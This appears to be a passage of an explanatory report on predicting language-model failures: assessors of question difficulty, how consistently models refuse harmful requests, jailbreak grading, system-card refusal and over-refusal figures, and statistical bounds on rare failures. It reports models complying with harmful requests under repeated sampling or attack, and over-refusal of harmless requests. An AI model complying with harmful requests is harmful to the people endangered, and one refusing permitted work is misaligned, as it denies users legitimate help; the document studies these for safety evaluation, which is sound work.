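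Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Predicting 90% for every item gives a score of 0.09 for all three models. Predicting each item's p instead would leave the score unchanged for A, halve it for C and reduce it to zero for B.

### Scoring what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues predict success from several kinds of difficulty at once. They call such a predictor an assessor. Before a model answers a question, the assessor estimates how likely the model is to get it right. Their method has four steps.

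1. **Describe the demands.** There are 18 scales, each running from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. Ten simple additions in one exercise need no more skill than one addition, but they offer more chances for a slip.
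2. **Score the items.** GPT-4o applied written descriptions of the levels to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 scores. A well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o also rated how hard each answer is to guess, which separates open questions from multiple-choice ones.
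3. **Measure abilities.** Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the items. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate at each level, using only items whose other demands were no higher than that level. They then fitted a falling curve and took the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability.
4. **Train the assessor.** For each model, a program learned to predict success from the 18 demand levels and the guessing score. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

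A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails half the items at level 4, so it can't handle that level reliably. Ability is the same kind of quantity as METR's 50% horizon. Unlike the difficulty and ability values of item response theory, these levels and abilities don't depend on which other models took the test.

The abilities also help to explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. The assessor learns directly from the demand levels and the model's results rather than from these abilities, so it can pick up combinations of demands that comparing one scale at a time would miss.

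The assessors' average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate models, was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks that Zhou and colleagues had left out of the training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks they had left out. They also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but its average fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip.

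These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the final version in 2026, and Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a headline figure of about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, taken from the preprint and reported as accuracy. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so a program that always predicted success would have 71% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

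The assessors probably get worse on new benchmarks because the training items didn't cover enough combinations of demands, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. The fall was largest, at 0.05 to 0.11, for models that reason before answering, which are the most like the models people use today. The strongest of the 15, OpenAI's o1, also succeeded fairly often at the highest level, so the items were too easy to show its limits. This problem must be worse for the much stronger models of late 2026.

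### Knowing how many will fail and knowing which

Zhou and colleagues also report an average calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks, which looks almost perfect. To calculate this error, one groups similar predictions, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. If an assessor gives the model about a 70% chance on each of a hundred questions and the model gets 70 right, the assessor is well calibrated on that group.

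Good calibration is enough for planning. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the items right. A company with 10,000 similar questions could predict about 1,570 failures and expect to be off by no more than 100 or so. It could then budget for refunds or hire the right number of people to handle complaints.

An assessor whose predictions are correct on average may still be unable to identify which customers will complain. A benchmark average of 84%, for example, is perfectly calibrated on the questions it comes from, but it gives every question the same chance of success. To be useful for single cases, an assessor's predictions must also differ widely between questions. A company can act on each question if the assessor predicts 99% for some and 20% for others.

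Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. The average error of the demand-based assessors rose from 0.01 to 0.02 on new tasks and to 0.04 on new benchmarks. These errors are still small, which suggests that the assessors mostly became less certain on unfamiliar questions instead of staying confident and being wrong.

### Declining the riskiest questions

A company can use an assessor to identify questions that a model will probably get wrong, then decline them, send them to another model or give them to a person. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the value of predicting failures with two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other is better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because its owner can avoid using it at night.

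*PredictaBoard* is a benchmark for pairs of a language model and an assessor, which predicts the model's chance of answering each question correctly. It scores the two together because an assessor can perfectly predict a model that always fails, even though that model is useless. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the questions by predicted chance of success, reject the least promising first, and plot the model's accuracy on the rest. This accuracy-rejection curve shows what share of the questions the model can accept while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

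One study tested 41 models with 12 simple assessors each, for a total of 492 pairs. The assessors used only the text of the question. They were trained on some items from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and then predicted success or failure on others. Most were hardly better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. At a required accuracy of 80%, the best pairs could still accept a good share of the questions. That share dropped sharply at 90% and was close to zero for every assessor beyond 95%. Results were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks the assessors had not been trained on.

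A rough calculation shows why the share falls so sharply. It assumes that the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width, and that the AUROC determines how far apart the curves are. The table gives the share of questions that a model could accept. The left column is close to the best results in *PredictaBoard*, where the most accurate model scored 75%. The right column uses the figures for o1 and its demand-based assessor.

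| Required accuracy | 75% accurate model, AUROC 0.70 | 84% accurate model, AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 24% | 89% |
| 95% | 3% | 67% |
| 99% | almost none | 19% |

With an AUROC of 0.70, the assessor scores many failures as highly as the typical success, so the company has to reject nearly every question to remove enough of them. With a better model and a better assessor, it could reject far fewer at 95%, but at 99% it would still have to reject four questions in five. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and an assessor that could recognise a group of very safe questions would do better than the table shows.

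The two assessors' AUROCs may differ more because of the questions than because of the methods. Zhou and colleagues also tried an assessor that, like those in *PredictaBoard*, used only a numerical summary of the words in a question, and its AUROC was about 0.81. Their items came from 20 benchmarks, some very easy and others very hard, so an assessor can score well by recognising whether a question comes from an easy benchmark or a hard one. Picking out the failures within one benchmark is harder. A company whose questions are all of one type should therefore expect an AUROC below 0.84.

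The best pair also depended on the required accuracy. Some pairs accepted more questions than others at 80% but fewer at 90%, so a company has to decide what error rate it can tolerate before choosing a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that people may trust a model too much when an assessor monitors it.

### Other ways to predict

*PredictaBoard* doesn't let assessors see the model's answer. This avoids generating answers to questions the model will fail and prevents persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessor, but it also withholds information in the answer that could help predict whether it is correct. Assessors may use the model's internal activity while it reads the question. None of the 12 simple assessors did, so 0.7 is unlikely to be the limit even on MMLU-Pro.

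Pacchiardi and colleagues describe several earlier methods. In 2022, researchers trained language models to estimate their own chance of knowing an answer, which worked fairly well on familiar questions and poorly on new kinds of task. Others used a small model to predict the success of a larger one, and nearly halved the errors on some tasks. All assessors need a record of each model's successes and failures, which is hard to keep up to date because developers replace their models every few months. One response is to train a single assessor on many models at once, so that it needs a new model's results on only a few questions.

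Methods for predicting an agent's success are less advanced. Few of the items that Zhou and colleagues scored involve using tools or adapting to events, so demand levels are largely untested on agent tasks. The model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data can estimate the chance of success on a new task, but only from the task's length. Their procedure would work with other descriptions of a task, and several demand levels might well predict success better than length does. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting any such description against the tasks' estimated difficulty before relying on it, because an average fit can hide a range in which the description predicts nothing.

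For now, someone who delegates work to an agent may have little information beyond its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Metavert recommends using the 80% horizon rather than the 50% one to decide how much to hand over without review. At that length, the agent still fails one task in five on average, and the horizon doesn't show which tasks will fail.

### Predicting what a model tends to do

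All of these assessors predict whether a model can do something. Judging safety often requires knowing what the model tends to do, such as whether it will refuse a dangerous request or take a forbidden shortcut. Researchers call these tendencies propensities. Zhou and colleagues say that users could add scales for them, but they describe safety demands as future work in the supplement to the *Nature* version. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose replacing right and wrong answers with safety scores, but haven't yet done so.

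The change is difficult because caution, unlike ability, can be excessive. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest the caution that helps with dangerous requests can hurt with harmless ones. A scale for caution would therefore need both a lower and an upper limit, and the 50% point of a single falling curve couldn't represent both.

Prediction is also harder when people choose requests in order to make the model fail. An assessor learns from past requests, so an attacker can look for wordings unlike any of them. An attacker who had a copy of the assessor could even use it to find the requests most likely to cause a failure. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect the benefit to be greater, because safety researchers can use the same predictions to find and fix weaknesses before a model's release.

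Harmful answers are also rare, so a company would have to review many requests to catch even a fraction of them. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is harmful, and that an assessor separates harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.85, as in the right column of the table. If the company flagged the riskiest 1% of a million requests, it would have to review 10,000. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers and miss the other 800.

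## How consistently do models refuse the same hazardous request?

Most hazardous requests have no answer key, so a tester has to judge whether a model's reply would help someone do harm. The per-request failure probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given request is harmful. Testers can estimate it the same way as p.

### How testers score a refusal

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) sorts answers into three classes. An answer counts as a refusal if it clearly declines, as partial if it gives limited information with warnings, and as compliance if it gives real help. Many benchmarks have only two classes, safe and unsafe, so their designers must decide whether partial answers count as safe or unsafe. Testers usually have another language model, known as the judge, sort the answers, because reading tens of thousands of them by hand takes too long.

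The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three graders on eight methods of getting models to answer harmful requests, using 50 requests and three small models. The first grader counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which gave an average success rate of 68.3%. The second, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave 20.0%. The third, a language model that checked whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was, gave 26.8%.

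One of the eight methods had a success rate of 96.0% when graded with the phrase list and 2.7% when graded with the language model. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from this method and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping. No grader was always the strictest. Another method had a success rate of 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model. The graders also differed in how they chose among several answers to one request, and the study has no human labels to show which grader was right.

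A refusal rate is also misleading on its own, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Testers therefore measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but had a higher over-refusal rate.

### Twenty answers to each prompt

Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 direct harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt at four temperatures between 0 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new sample. This produced 20 answers per prompt from each model, or 70,080 in total, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled them all.

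All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns count flips among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Model | Answers that refuse | Prompts with a flip in 20 answers | Prompts where fewer than 16 of 20 agree | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 27.3 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 23.6 |
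| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3 | 26.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 22.8 |

Between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once. Qwen 3 refused most often but also had the highest flip rate, while Gemma refused least often and had the lowest, so a higher refusal rate did not mean more consistent refusals.

With 20 answers per prompt, even a small chance of a different label on each answer can produce a high flip rate. If we treat anything short of a full refusal as a failure, 17.8% of the prompts flipped, averaged over the four models. If each model had refused every prompt with the same probability, like model A in the first section, about 94% would have flipped. The U-shaped curve of model C would give about 44%. So on hazardous requests, these models were closer to model B, which always does the same thing with the same item.

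Most of the compliant answers came from models that complied with the same prompt repeatedly. In 87% of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, none of the 20 answers complied. In about half of the other 454, the model complied roughly half the time or more, so one or two answers would often have revealed the problem.

Larsen warns that testers using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This seems unlikely for the overall refusal rate. When answers were labeled as either refusals or non-refusals, an average of only 3.2% of the answers to a prompt differed from its most common label. With 876 prompts, the standard error from drawing new answers is therefore at most about 0.6 percentage points, although the verdict on a single prompt is much less certain.

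For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen drew one of the 20 answers to each prompt at random and compared its label with the majority label for that prompt. The labels matched 92.5% of the time. The majority of three answers matched 95.1% of the time, and the majority of ten matched 97.8%. Compared only with answers at the same temperature, single answers matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the drawn answers also count toward the majority.

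The majority label is also a poor measure of how safely a model handles a hazardous request. If a model refuses a request 11 times and complies 9 times, the majority label is "refuse", even though the estimated chance that it complies each time is 45%. Larsen's advice to take at least three answers per prompt is reasonable for learning what a model usually does, but learning whether it ever complies can take thousands of answers.

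### Which requests are unstable

Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same label. The share of unstable prompts varied greatly with the subject:

| Subject | Prompts | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 89 |
| Hacking | 118 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20 |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0 |

Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, at 45.9%. Larsen argues that models are least consistent where it is unclear what counts as harm. Reproducing a passage from a book may be harmless or may infringe someone's rights, while training probably gives models much clearer guidance on self-harm. If so, the overall flip rate overstates how inconsistent models are on the most dangerous requests, although the figure for hacking is still worrying.

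The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Larsen sorted the prompts by searching for keywords, and the table implies about 132 unstable prompts, more than the total reported for any of the four models. The self-harm result is based on only 15 prompts, so the true share of unstable ones could be as high as 18%. A prompt also counts as "stable" even if four of its 20 answers differ from the majority, and about 1% of the answers to self-harm prompts did differ.

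A prompt's wording partly predicts whether a model will respond to it consistently. Prompts with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" tended to be more stable, and prompts of several sentences tended to be less stable. A simple classifier using such surface features identified unstable prompts with an AUROC of 0.73, about as good as the best assessors in *PredictaBoard*. It may have worked partly by recognising copyright requests.

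### How many flips come from the grading?

More than half of the prompts that flipped switched only between refusal and a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate drops from 24.9% to 11.4%. Whether the difference between a refusal and a partial answer matters depends on the hazard. Limited information with a warning may be harmless in an answer about lock-picking but not in one about a weapon.

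The judges also disagreed with each other. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models, and the two judges gave the same label 89.1% of the time. That sounds high, but both labeled most answers as refusals, so random labels in the same proportions would have matched 71.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the judges closed:

(89.1 − 71.2) / (100 − 71.2) = 0.62

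Larsen calls this agreement substantial, but it looks weaker on the answers that matter most. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 2,915 answers as compliance, and the Llama judge labeled almost a third of these (940) as refusals. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so we don't know which judge was right more often.

When Larsen kept only the answers both judges agreed on, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that the difference doesn't measure judge error. Dropping disputed answers also removes real changes in behaviour that produced borderline text, and it leaves in any mistakes that both judges made.

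A cleaner test is to give a judge the same text more than once. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times to 643 prompts, and Haiku labeled those answers inconsistently for only one prompt. Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 prompts, and Haiku's labels were inconsistent for nine of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's prompts, it caused about 51 of the 81. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

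Even a small error rate in the judge matters when a prompt counts as flipping if one of its 20 labels differs from the rest. If a model refused every time and the judge mislabeled 1% of refusals at random, about 18% of prompts would appear to flip. Judges' errors probably cluster on ambiguous answers, which would lower this figure, but a flip rate is still likely to be too high if no one has checked the judge's labels.

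It is unclear how far the results apply to the larger models most people now use. All four models tested are small and much weaker, and Larsen ran them without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the user's message. Size alone may not make a model more consistent, since Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones on agent tasks.

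### What the chain of thought settles

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much of the variation in refusals comes from the chain of thought. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, and a grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full, convincing help).

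Suppose half the answers to a prompt follow one reasoning chain and all score 0, while the other half follow another chain and all score 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for the prompt but zero within each chain. Measuring both in effect splits the variance within an item a second time, into variation between chains and variation between answers that follow the same chain.

Fixing the chain removed much of the variation in all four models. For gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, though its variation was already small because it refuses so often. A user gets a new chain with every attempt, so the answers can still vary. Testers also need a new chain for each answer, because several answers from one chain would make the model look far more consistent than it is.

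Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 prompts on which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to opposite results. The model refused 15 times out of 15 after one opening and had an average score of 0.98 after the other. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

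These prompts are unusual by design, but they show that a model can fail on a request about half the time even though its answer is predictable from almost every completed chain. Someone who reads the chain before the answer appears could predict a refusal on such prompts much better than someone who sees only the request.

### What developers report

Developers publish refusal rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports the percentage of harmful requests to which the model responded without helping the user do harm, and the percentage of harmless requests it refused. It gives both figures for the model alone, accessed through Anthropic's programming interface (API), and for the claude.ai website, which adds a system prompt.

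| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt reduced the number of harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests from 533 to 47. It added 34 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. The system prompt also changed the ranking, since Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 without it and better with it. A company that builds its own product on the API can't assume that the website's rate applies to its customers. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version, because Anthropic released its successor in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced.)

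Anthropic deliberately grades these answers strictly, to see more kinds of possible failure. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic counts such answers as failures, though Larsen's judges might have called them partial.

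The card also reports that, on the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety and 99.30% of those about suicide and self-harm, both well above its average. But in simulated conversations of several turns, it responded appropriately throughout in only 84% of those about child safety and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm, with margins of error of 6 and 14 points. On claude.ai, the conversation rates were 100% and 94%. The conversation tests use different grading rules, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a high refusal rate on single messages is weak evidence of how a model handles the same hazard in a long conversation.

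Anthropic gives margins of error for the single-message tests but not the number of prompts or the number of answers per prompt. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 0.47% rate of harmful answers on claude.ai comes from a few prompts that always get harmful answers or from many that occasionally do. Anthropic gives more detail about a new conversation test on influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

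All these tests leave out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as classifiers that block risky requests, and these can greatly change the refusal rate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of long agent tasks, evaluators reported that it refused about 35%. Its over-refusal rate on the API, without those safeguards, was 0.01%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. These figures are compatible if few sessions involve biology or cybersecurity, but a biologist would then trigger the safeguards far more often than average.

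OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of responses in which neither the text nor the model's actions break OpenAI's safety policies. It divides the results by type of harm and charts them against over-refusal. Because models had come close to perfect scores on its older tests, OpenAI built the test conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It warns that the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use. In describing the main tests, OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts they contain or how many answers the model gives to each.

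One of OpenAI's other tests does measure consistency. Simulated attackers make n attempts to get harmful help, and the model passes only if they all fail. This works like pass^k, except that the attackers can adjust their approach as they go. The test is much more demanding than an average over single attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cybersecurity requests. Its chance of withstanding ten independent attempts could be anywhere from 41%, if it were like model A, to 91.5%, if it were like model B.

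## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

A model that refuses every hazardous request in a test may still fail on one attempt in a thousand. A test without failures can't show that the failure rate is zero, but it puts an upper limit on that rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share f of all attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets through n attempts without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To find the limit, we look for the value of f at which such a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

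(1 − f)^n = 0.05

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from finding the failure rate f that would give a 5% chance of no failures in n trials, so (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, log(1 − f) is almost equal to −f, so f is about 3/n. We can therefore claim a failure rate below 1% after 300 trials with no failures, but we need about 3 million to claim a rate below one in a million.

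The 95% means that if the true failure rate were at or above the limit, a test of this size would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. The probability that the true rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. For the largest of the paper's eight test sets, with 2,100 items, the limit is 0.14%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still pass all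 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, 73.1% of the time.

When a model passes every prompt in a test, the result is more informative about common failures than about rare ones. Suppose we think a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no failures on 520 prompts raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 93%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises it only to 56%.

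Kaur also argues that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one, by a factor of 1.4 when the candidate failure rates are 1% and 0.5%. This is correct but easy to misread. Both results favor the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

### What counts as a trial

If a model answers one request 300 times without failing, the 1% limit applies to that request's failure probability. If it answers 300 different requests once each without failing, the limit applies only to the average across the population they came from, and any one of them could fail far more often. A request that fails 30% of the time will still pass a single test 70% of the time.

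The trials must also be independent, but prompts written from one template are related, like the translated questions in MGSM. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 2,100 items then count as about 620, and the limit rises from 0.14% to roughly 0.5%. (This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a model of the dependence itself for exact work.)

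Repeated answers to the same prompt have the same problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt of about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But a user receives one answer, and the failure rate per answer can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640.

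The grader must catch every failure too. If it misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Finally, the test requests must come from the same population as the requests the model will receive in use. Without some link between the two, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use, because the dangerous requests may be of a kind the test left out. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real messages. However, those messages came from ordinary use, and the benchmark prompts may be more similar to real attackers' requests.

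### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft built to this standard would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

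In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

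Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining bug causes fewer failures than the one before, so it takes longer to find.

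The exception is a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If an input arrives once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing are enough. A tester can likewise collect a few million answers from a language model by running many copies at once, without waiting for real users. Finding millions of independent and realistic requests, and grading the answers reliably, is harder. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a feasible maximum, which would put the limit at 0.003%.

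Littlewood and Strigini approach the question from the other side and ask what a clean record lets us expect. For an observer with no prior view of the failure rate, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. If we count requests instead of hours, a model that has handled 1,000 requests without a failure has a 50% chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of handling the next million. Someone who started with different beliefs about the system would get different figures, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that this can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Anyone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have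 been confident of them before the test began.

### One average, different risks

The rule of three only puts an upper bound on the average failure rate, so it can't distinguish between models like A and B in the first section. Suppose model D has a 0.1% chance of failing on each request, while model E always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others. Both fail on 0.1% of single attempts.

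If a tester sends each of 1,000 randomly chosen requests once, either model has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the tester instead sends each request 1,000 times, model D will fail at least once on 63% of the requests (1 − 0.999^1000), and model E will fail at least once on 0.1% of them.

If many users each ask once, the two models will give the same number of harmful answers. But a person who can repeat a request 1,000 times will probably get a harmful answer from model D, whatever the request, and will almost never get one from model E. Model E is also easier to repair, since its developer has to find and fix its response to only one request in 1,000.

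Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a formula for the cases in between. They assume that failure probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The mean failure probability is α / (α + β). The U-shaped curve that Wang fitted to benchmark results belongs to this family.

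A request with failure probability f has a chance of (1 − f)^N of surviving N attempts without a harmful answer. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives, for large N,

share of requests that have failed at least once ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C is the constant Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that have failed at least once grows faster when α is larger. When α is 0.5, 68% of the requests that had not yet failed do so with every tenfold increase in attempts. When α is 0.1, only 21% do, because many requests have a failure probability of practically zero. Feng and colleagues say in one passage that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the reverse.

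The table shows the share of requests that have failed at least once, for four ways of spreading the same 0.1% average.

| How the risk is spread | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D: 0.1% on every request | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Beta, α = 0.5, β = 499.5 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 42% | 78% |
| Beta, α = 0.001, β = 0.999 (U-shaped) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
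| Model E: one request in 1,000 always fails | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their formula on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using all twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two graders. For each combination, they made 100 attempts per request, estimated α from the number of harmful answers to each request, and forecast how many requests would get at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts.

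To forecast the share of requests that will survive N attempts, multiply the share that survived the first 100 by (100 / N)^α. If 40% survived the first 100 and α is 0.4, the share expected to survive 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 16%, so 84% would have failed.

On average, the forecasts missed the true figure by 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's true failure probability equals its observed rate, missed by 12.04 points because it treats a request with no failures in 100 attempts as if it could never fail. The forecasts therefore reduced the error by 86.2%, matching the paper's abstract. The introduction gives an error of 1.25 points and a reduction of 89.6%, which don't match the detailed results.

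The forecast still understated the risk in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as 6 points. The test covers only a tenfold extrapolation, and in every combination at least 72% of the requests had failed by the 1,000th attempt. The test is therefore weak evidence about models that fail once in a million attempts. The fitted α and β apply only to the set of requests, attack method, model and grader that produced them.

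The ranking of attack methods can change as attempts accumulate. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. Someone comparing only single attempts would have misjudged which method was the greater threat.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating a request, without any attack method, raises the risk of a harmful answer. They gave five small open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests in their plain wording and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. They also took one answer per request at temperature 0. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

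| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to five of the 313 requests when it answered each one once, and to about 232 (74%) when it answered each one 10,000 times. A request counts even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so 74% isn't a user's chance of getting a harmful answer. A small test would miss most failures of this kind. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, 20 answers to it will all be safe 98% of the time.

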